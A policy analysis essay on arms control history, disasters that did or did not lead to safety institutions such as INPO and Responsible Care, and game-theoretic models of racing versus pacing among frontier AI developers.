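New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, saying it could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. It still promised to respect the limits, but the United States had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to check that it did.

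In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on their strategic nuclear weapons. The following day, an American official quoted by RFE/RL called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate".

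China has refused to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Equal limits would leave it free to build more, while a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. In November 2026 the leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". A major treaty followed the 1985 statement two years later, but the two superpowers were already negotiating about missiles when they made it.

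Some critics regard this record as typical. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states can agree on arms control only when relations are good enough that they hardly need it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that Washington is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The United States withdrew five years after it accused Russia over the missile, which fits this complaint.

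Gray's argument fits 1963 and 1972 less well, because the superpowers made agreements in those years despite deep hostility. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise finds that agreements are possible in tense periods. Critics and defenders may also be judging arms control by different aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all of them in a single treaty. A government that signed partly for advantage has reason to leave once the advantage is gone, even if the treaty still makes war less likely.

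### What the working agreements depended on

The successful limits applied to things that the parties could count or measure, such as battleships, missile silos, kilograms of plutonium and the debris from atmospheric tests. A laboratory's intentions are much harder to measure, and Fujimoto and Benz note that there is no comparable method for verifying AI systems. Negotiators can sometimes find a physical substitute for what worries them, as when they chose to inspect nuclear material instead of searching for bombs.

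The parties also had to be able to detect a breach before it gave the violator a decisive advantage. A battleship took years to build, so a rival that spotted one under construction had time to start its own. Better detection can make up for a weapon that is quicker to build, but only if states accept the closer monitoring this requires.

Rough parity or mutual vulnerability helped the strongest states accept limits. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union saw the proposed controls as a way to keep it behind. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Parity with one rival may not be enough once another grows stronger, as the American complaints about China show.

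Some agreements required weaker parties to accept unequal status. Japan did so for 14 years under the interwar naval treaties, and most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still do. Those members got access to civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, and many had a powerful ally to protect them. A country that expects to catch up has much less reason to accept permanently lower status.

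## Disasters that produced institutions, and disasters that did not

The test ban of 1963 came less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. Cases like these suggest that rivals cooperate only after a disaster or a narrow escape. Some disasters have led to lasting institutions within a year, while others that killed far more people changed very little.

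### How an event becomes a rule

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The last condition matters because it leaves officials no chance to settle the matter quietly. John Kingdon, who had introduced the idea in the 1980s, also counted powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) argued that this definition was too broad.

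Kingdon's main point was that problems and proposals develop separately. Specialists may spend years on a proposal that nobody in power wants. After a disaster, politicians briefly look for something to do, and a proposal that is ready has a large advantage over one that isn't.

For a disaster to bring about lasting change, people have to notice it and broadly agree on who or what was to blame. Someone needs a suitable proposal ready and a coalition strong enough to get it adopted. The new rule then has to keep working after the public has lost interest.

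The American drug law of 1938 shows all of these steps. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing its safety. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The deaths made national news. Blame was easy to assign, since one company had made the product and no law had required it to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it didn't.

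A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933. Women's organisations had campaigned for it, but manufacturers had helped delay it. After the deaths, its supporters added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938. Because companies had to apply to the FDA for each new drug, the check continued long after most people had forgotten the elixir.

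Getting attention is the easiest step in turning a disaster into an institution. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Once an issue was on the agenda, interest groups tried either to widen the debate or to contain it.

### Quick responses

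| Event | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, April 1912 | Convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | 21 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | US drug law, June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963; test ban, August 1963 | 8 and 9 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, December 1979 | 9 months |
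| Bhopal, December 1984 | Responsible Care in the United States, October 1989 | 4 years 10 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on notifying nuclear accidents, September 1986 | 5 months |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 (not in force) | 5 years 4 months |

These intervals end when the parties adopted the response, which can be long before it had any effect. About 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank. The ship had lifeboats for barely half of the people on board, yet it carried more than British law required. The official scale stopped at ships of 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* was more than four times that size. The 1914 convention called for a lifeboat place for everyone, a continuous radio watch on large passenger ships and a patrol to look for ice. War broke out before the convention could take full effect, and governments negotiated a replacement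 in 1929. Meanwhile, shipping companies had added lifeboats on their own.

A rule written to prevent a repeat of the last disaster can also make a different one more likely. In July 1915 the excursion ship *Eastland* rolled over in the Chicago River, killing more than 800 people. The ship was already top-heavy, and its owners had recently added lifeboats and rafts to the upper decks. The historian George Hilton argued that the added weight caused the accident.

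The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss, not a disaster, but it frightened both leaders. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive, and at the height of the crisis both governments resorted to broadcasting their offers on the radio. Specialists had already suggested a direct link. It cost very little and neither side could gain by making it fail, so the governments' choice was close to that of Hume's two neighbours deciding whether to drain a meadow. The test ban was harder to agree on, but diplomats had been working on drafts since 1958 and could fall back on a version that needed no inspectors.

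After Chernobyl, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for almost three days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before, and negotiators turned them into a convention in a few weeks that summer. The convention obliges countries to warn others of an accident that might affect them, but not to build safer reactors. Governments didn't adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

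The fastest international responses required little of governments. A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to set up a telephone link or issue warnings, so a fright can be enough to get it to sign. The two industry responses in the table required more, because companies had to spend money on safety that partly benefited their competitors.

### Three Mile Island and the nuclear operators

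On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation got out. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but the warning from that incident had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

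Electric utilities in general lost market value after the accident, according to a study cited in Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). Barnett and King also quote the first chairman of the industry's new institute, who concluded that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from that remark.

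A numerical example shows why the risk of being hurt by one another's accidents did not by itself make the operators careful. Suppose there are 50 operators with one plant each. Better training would cost an operator 30 and reduce its expected losses from an accident by 20. It would also reduce the expected losses of the other 49 operators by 1 each, because an accident anywhere would bring stricter rules for everyone. The training is worth 69 to the industry but only 20 to the operator buying it, so no operator buys it. If an insurer charges badly run plants 15 more, training saves the operator 35, which is more than it costs.

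The operators began working on a joint institute almost at once. In a transcript from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, one of its directors dates the idea to April and May 1979. In an August memo, the NRC official Mattson (1979) wrote that some 250 chief executives still had to be convinced and that the institute was planning regional meetings to win them over. In October, a presidential commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was in place by December.

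**Inspection by peers.** INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, spends about two weeks watching how people work and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. The public never sees the grades, but the chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare, and a poor grade is embarrassing in front of their peers. According to *INPO and the industry*, a 1985 conference paper, most operating plants would have had at least four evaluations by the end of that year.

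INPO also accredits training, helps struggling plants, and circulates reports of faults, a practice that might have prevented the original accident. Pate (1986), then its president, listed these as its main programmes from the start. Utility executives make up the board, but the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an advisory council drawn mainly from outside the industry.

**Insurance.** In the memo, Mattson expected that only INPO members could join a planned mutual insurance scheme. The industry's mutual insurer now requires membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that federal law had made the operators each other's insurers, because all of them must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own cover. This was a weaker motive in 1979 than he suggests, since the law then capped each contribution at $5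 million per reactor. The operators probably worried more about new regulations and public opposition.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the directors of the company running the plant that management was at fault, and the chairman and president soon left.

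Rees, who conducted more than a hundred interviews, concluded that INPO had transformed the industry. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so the drop can't be attributed to INPO alone. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight also disputed that oversight had improved as much as the NRC claimed, citing "high priority" safety issues that had stayed open for nearly 20 years. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

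In 1979 American electricity companies mostly held regional monopolies, so INPO's members could teach one another how to run their plants without losing customers, an advantage that most industries lack.

Oil companies tried something similar under less favourable conditions. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. *Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, called for more effective government oversight and a change in the industry's safety culture. The commission wanted a safety institute modelled on INPO and independent of the industry's lobbyists. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, set up a safety centre within its own organisation.

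### Bhopal and the chemical companies

On the night of 2 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that associations adopt them only in industries that the public and government distrust.

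The American chemical producers' trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, following a Canadian programme of the same name. All of its roughly 180 members had to accept ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each could decide by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

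Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the emissions of 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a plant's total was

*E* = Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ,

where *e*ₖ is the number of pounds of chemical *k* that it released and *w*ₖ is 1 divided by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. One pound of a chemical with a threshold of one pound therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

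Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies or plants, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left the programme during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990 among non-members but not among members.

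Later researchers tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joined.

| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Membership and pollution, 1988–2001 | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Membership and accidents, 1988–2001 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Outside certification and pollution, 1996–2010 | No clear effect |
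| Li and colleagues | Outside certification and accidents, 1996–2010 | No clear effect |

The first two studies appear to conflict. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, at a time when average pollution was falling by 4 per cent a year. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership made accidents less likely. Its two estimates of the reduction are 69.3 per cent and less than a quarter of that, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence.

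Companies had different reasons to prevent explosions and to reduce routine emissions. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant and make the news, while routine emissions are hard for outsiders to judge and mostly harm people who live nearby. A programme without penalties could plausibly help companies do what already suited them, but not get them to do much else.

From 2005, the association required its members to be certified by outside auditors. Two studies found no detectable improvement as a result: *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018). One likely reason is that the auditors certified how a company managed safety and pollution, not how much it polluted.

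Responsible Care may still have worked from the companies' point of view. Barnett and King argue that an industry's reputation is a kind of commons, since one company's accident damages the rest. They found that accidents did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and less once the industry had founded Responsible Care. The fading memory of Bhopal might explain part of that decline. But companies can repair a shared reputation either by becoming safer or by persuading people that they are safer, and persuasion is often cheaper, whereas herders can't restore a shared pasture by changing what people believe about it.

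King and Lenox compared the programme with INPO, which involved fewer companies, faced less economic competition and could turn to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs penalties from informed outsiders. The evidence on certification fits this, since an auditor without the power to punish made no detectable difference.

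Congress also acted after Bhopal. In 1986 it passed a law that required plants to report their toxic emissions publicly, and King and Lenox used those reports to test the industry's claims. In 1990 it required companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what a catastrophic accident might look like and write a prevention plan. These duties closely resembled those of Responsible Care (Coglianese and Nash 2006), but a company could not escape them by leaving a trade association.

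### Two pandemics

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, more than the First World War, but governments created no international institution to prevent another. Some countries reformed their own health services. South Africa passed a public health law in 1919, and New Zealand did so in 1920 after an official inquiry. But when governments revised the international convention on infectious diseases in 1926, they added smallpox and typhus and left influenza out.

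Wartime censorship and news of the war limited the attention given to the 1918 influenza pandemic. Doctors also disagreed about its cause. Many blamed a bacterium, and scientists did not isolate a human influenza virus until 1933. There was no vaccine and no reliable test, so even an energetic campaigner would have had little to propose.

SARS, a new respiratory disease, killed fewer than 800 people in 2003, yet governments adopted much stronger international health rules in 2005. They had been revising the rules since 1995, and SARS showed how quickly a disease could spread through air travel and how much damage a government could do by hiding an outbreak.

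COVID-19 killed millions and got as much attention as any event in recent history. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. But they postponed the most contentious part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. The agreement has no legal force because countries can't sign it until they have adopted the annex.

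Rich countries want scientists to get samples and genetic data quickly, as KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines unusually fast. Rich countries then bought most of the early doses, so poorer countries want a binding promise that if they share data, they will get some of the resulting vaccines and drugs. One proposal would limit the data to users who register and sign a contract with the World Health Organization (WHO) that might oblige them to supply some products cheaply.

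This bargain is difficult because a country has to share its data at the start of an outbreak and loses its leverage by doing so. The vaccines arrive months later, when a government that promised to send them abroad faces voters who want them at home. In 2021 both India and the European Union restricted vaccine exports. The country that has to act first therefore has little reason to rely on a general promise of solidarity, just as the Soviet Union had little reason in 1946 to rely on an American promise to give up its bombs later.

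In May 2026, after negotiators missed their first deadline for the pandemic agreement's annex on pathogen sharing, The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reported that the annex would go back for more talks. By November they had held nine rounds without reaching a deal, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, and planned more for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Even if negotiators meet it, 60 countries must ratify the pandemic agreement before it takes effect.

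Despite the delay, governments did learn something from the pandemic. In 2024 they amended the existing health rules, which already bound almost every country, and most of the changes took effect in September 2025. As with Chernobyl, governments found it easier to agree on exchanging warnings than on who would bear the cost of being safer.

### Is a catastrophe necessary?

People can create institutions without first suffering a disaster, as the Montreal Protocol shows. Governments signed it before ozone loss had caused mass harm and before scientists had proved what was causing it. The ozone hole was arguably a focusing event, a shock that revealed the possibility of greater harm, but the shock came from a measurement rather than a catastrophe. In 1967, governments likewise agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had stationed one there. The villagers of Törbel limited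 the number of cows on their pasture without first losing it.

A catastrophe more plausibly raises the chance of cooperation or brings it forward. But people who argue this usually start from famous institutions and look back for a disaster. Suppose that 100 disasters lead to 10 institutions, and that another 10 institutions arise without any disaster. Half of the institutions then followed a disaster, but only one disaster in ten produced an institution. Nobody can calculate the one-in-ten figure from a list of successes, because the list leaves out the other 90 disasters.

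Two accidents at sea in 1987 show how much a list of disasters that produced institutions can leave out. In March, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Governments tightened the international rules for such ferries the following year. In December, the *Doña Paz* collided with an oil tanker in the Philippines, probably killing more than 4,000 people. No comparable change in international rules followed. The convention on safety at sea did not apply to the *Doña Paz* because it was sailing between two Philippine ports. Its passengers were mostly poor people travelling home for Christmas.

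Other disasters had no chance of changing policy because almost nobody heard of them. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, and no convention followed. Chernobyl released much more radiation, but it also sent fallout over countries that the Soviet Union couldn't silence. Near misses are even easier to hide. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The incident became public only in the 1990s. An AI incident that only the developer knows about would have no chance of changing policy either.

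Even where a rule followed a disaster, it might have arrived anyway. The Senate had already passed versions of the American drug bill before the elixir killed anyone. The deaths probably made the law stronger and brought it forward, but nobody can say by how many years. Barnett and King warn against the related mistake of assuming that because an institution exists, it solves the problem it was supposedly created for. Responsible Care, for example, would look like a success if judged only by its founding.

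### What separates the two groups

The number of deaths in a disaster explains very little about whether it produces an institution. Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), while the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions and produced no international agreement. Any explanation has to be tentative because the sample is small and not random, but a few differences recur.

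Successful reformers usually had most of the answer before the disaster. The drug bill, the draft test ban and the guidelines on nuclear accidents already existed, whereas nobody knew what to regulate during the 1918 influenza pandemic. It also helped if people could agree on the cause. Everyone could understand that a ship had too few lifeboats or that a medicine was untested, but governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began.

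In the cases that produced institutions, the people who had to act expected to suffer if they did nothing. The two leaders in the Cuban missile crisis could have died in the war they feared, and the nuclear operators could have lost their businesses. The chemical companies, however, mainly risked public anger, which they could reduce without cutting their emissions. In the pandemic talks, the governments that would have to give up vaccines are the ones most likely to get them first without a treaty.

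A disaster does little to settle a dispute over who pays. It can persuade every country that a problem is serious and still leave each one wanting the others to pay. Pandemic negotiators have been in this position for more than a year. A disaster helps most in an assurance game, where it can convince each side that the other is now serious too. In a prisoner's dilemma, something still has to change the payoffs, such as INPO's insurance premiums or the NRC's power to close a plant.

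Those measures also kept working after attention faded. By the late 1980s few Americans thought much about Three Mile Island, but an operator with a poor grade still faced pressure from its insurer and its peers. Responsible Care put no such pressure on chemical companies.

Finally, all of these reforms came after accidents that society could survive and learn from. The *Titanic* was one ship among thousands, and passengers on later voyages benefited from its lesson. If the first full-scale disaster could be irreversible, the warning has to come from a smaller accident or a near miss that people take seriously.

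## What kind of collective-action problem AI competition is

Whether frontier developers face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how likely they think an AI disaster is, and they disagree about that.

### Is there a commons?

It isn't obvious what the shared resource would be in AI competition, though people often call it a tragedy of the commons. The table compares three candidates with a common-pool resource.

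| Possible commons | Hard to exclude users? | Does one party's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust in AI | Partly | Only if the party abuses it |
| Time to prepare | Yes | Yes, but mainly when the leader advances |
| A world safe from AI disasters | Yes | No |

Public trust resembles the shared reputation that Barnett and King found in the chemical industry. If one AI company's system causes a scandal, customers and politicians may turn against the others too. But selling products to a trusting public doesn't use up its trust, whereas grazing uses up grass even when herders follow every rule. Customers who can tell the companies apart may also blame only the one at fault.

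Time to prepare fits the model of a shared resource better. If a dangerous capability arrives a year early, regulators and safety researchers everywhere lose a year of preparation. But companies don't each use up a share of that time. A company behind the leader brings the capability's arrival forward only if it overtakes the leader or makes the leader speed up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms. The danger depends on how far the leader has moved beyond a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations. The threshold rises at a steady rate, so the gap closes if the leader pauses, much as grass grows back when fewer cattle graze. This margin of safety is probably the nearest thing to a commons in AI. But only the leader uses it up, so rules for dividing a resource among many users, like those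 at Törbel, don't fit it well.

A world safe from AI disasters is a public good, so the difficulty is getting somebody to provide it.

### Weakest link or best effort

If any developer of a sufficiently powerful system could cause a global disaster, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Suppose ten developers independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

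This makes restraint a weakest-link good, like polio eradication. But unlike a country where polio still circulates, a careless developer may gain a lead over its rivals, so helping it to be careful may not be enough.

Safety research is closer to a best-effort good, because every developer could use a method that one of them discovers. Rendall et al. note that no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing works less well if the method is expensive or slow, since the least careful developer may not adopt it.

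For smaller harms, such as fraud, protection depends on developers' total effort, so one company that makes its system harder to misuse does some good even if others don't. A precedent for sharing safety research may therefore be of little help in getting developers to slow down.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how much safety teams competing to build AI would give up to finish first. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

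A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will undercut the leader if

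*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore can't afford more safety than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With *e* = 0.5, the chance is 40 per cent.

If *n* teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1. The table compares the resulting chance of disaster with the average chance when every team knows every team's capability.

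| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the danger. So does more information about where each team stands, which the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. When a team doesn't know where it stands, cutting its precautions a little only slightly improves its chance of winning. If two teams know they are nearly level, a small cut can decide the race, so each keeps cutting further than the other.

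This doesn't show that secrecy is safer in general. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that teams compete less when disclosure shows them they are far apart. The teams in the 2013 model also choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond, and there secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Information about who is ahead may therefore make a race worse, but the same disclosure often also shows who is breaking an agreement, which makes the agreement easier to keep.

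### A worked example

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or to pace, meaning to slow down so that safety work can keep up. If both pace, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning 10, so each expects 5.

If either developer races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster, which leaves each developer with −20 instead of its usual payoff. A lone racer then expects 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, while the developer that paces expects −20*p*. If both race, each expects 5 − 25*p*.

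When the other developer paces, racing pays better if

10 − 30*p* > 6,

which means that *p* is below about 13 per cent. When the other developer races, racing always pays better, because 5 − 25*p* is greater than −20*p* for any *p* below 1. The situation is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below 13 per cent and an assurance game if it is above.

| | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
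| **Both pace** | 6 each | 6 each |
| **One races: payoff to the racer** | 8.5 | 4 |
| **One races: payoff to the other** | −1 | −4 |
| **Both race** | 3.75 each | 0 each |

If the risk is 20 per cent, a developer that is sure its rival will pace has no reason to race. If *x* is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is better when 6*x* − 4(1 − *x*) > 4*x*, so the developer has to be more than two thirds sure that its rival will pace. If the risk were 50 per cent, it would need to be only about 19 per cent sure.

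Suppose one developer believes the risk is 5 per cent and the other believes it is 20 per cent. The optimist races whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist expects this and races too, because it estimates a payoff of 0 from racing and −4 from pacing. Both would have preferred mutual pacing, but the pessimist can't rely on a promise from the optimist, which expects to gain 2.5 by breaking it.

The optimist could see evidence that the risk is above 13 per cent, or somebody could impose a penalty of more than 2.5 for racing. Either would create an assurance game, in which both developers would pace if each was confident enough that the other would.

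Suspicion can have the same effect as real disagreement. Suppose both developers believe the risk is 20 per cent, but each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is an optimist. Each can then be at most 60 per cent sure that the other will pace. That is less than two thirds, so both race.

The payoffs are invented, and the 13 per cent threshold depends on them. If the payoff for mutual pacing were 8 instead of 6, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. But real estimates of the danger could easily lie on both sides of such a threshold. Rendall and his co-authors quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

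### When each firm can see the other stop

In the worked example, the developers choose once and at the same time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep developing until they decide to stop for good. As in the example, when the risk is low, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, and when the risk is high, it stops if and only if its rival stops.

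If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. But if they find out too slowly, both firms may keep going until there is a disaster.

Each firm also has to trust that its rival is willing to stop at some point. The firms always race to disaster when trust is low, and may either stop at once or race to disaster when it is moderate. With moderate trust, better monitoring can make things worse, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision is tempted to let the rival stop first.

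*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can slow down and speed up again. When risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable. Patience and faster progress in safety research both favour pacing.

That model also shows when firms would want to pace. Suppose two evenly matched firms would see profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced. If safety advances at 60 per cent of full speed, keeping pace with it lowers their profit growth by 4 percentage points. Mutual pacing is then better for them only if racing brings an effective risk of disaster above 4 per cent a year. Below that, both prefer to race, so they have no collective-action problem with each other. Their conflict is with the public, whose losses the model leaves out.

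In the mathematics, both firms know how large the risk is, but real developers dispute its size. Their public statements don't settle what kind of problem they face either. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a general pause to a general race. The harder test is whether a developer would keep to the pause if it could pull ahead while everyone else held back.

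### What makes cooperation likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help companies cooperate. One is high trust, which in the worked example is a developer's confidence that its rival will pace. The other four correspond to the payoffs. The table starts from the 20 per cent case and shows how confident a developer has to be after a change of 2 in each payoff.

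| Factor | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | 67% |
| Shared upside: cooperation pays more | Both pace: 6 becomes 8 | 50% |
| Low exposure: cooperating alone costs less | Lone pacer: −4 becomes −2 | 50% |
| Low advantage: exploiting a cooperator pays less | Lone racer: 4 becomes 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside: mutual racing is worse | Both race: 0 becomes −2 | 50% |

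At 5 per cent risk, a lone racer gets 8.5, compared with 6 for pacing together, so only a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage can remove the temptation to race. More trust doesn't help, nor does reducing what a lone pacer would lose. Making mutual racing worse doesn't help if the developers choose only once, but it could deter cheating if they expect to deal with each other repeatedly.

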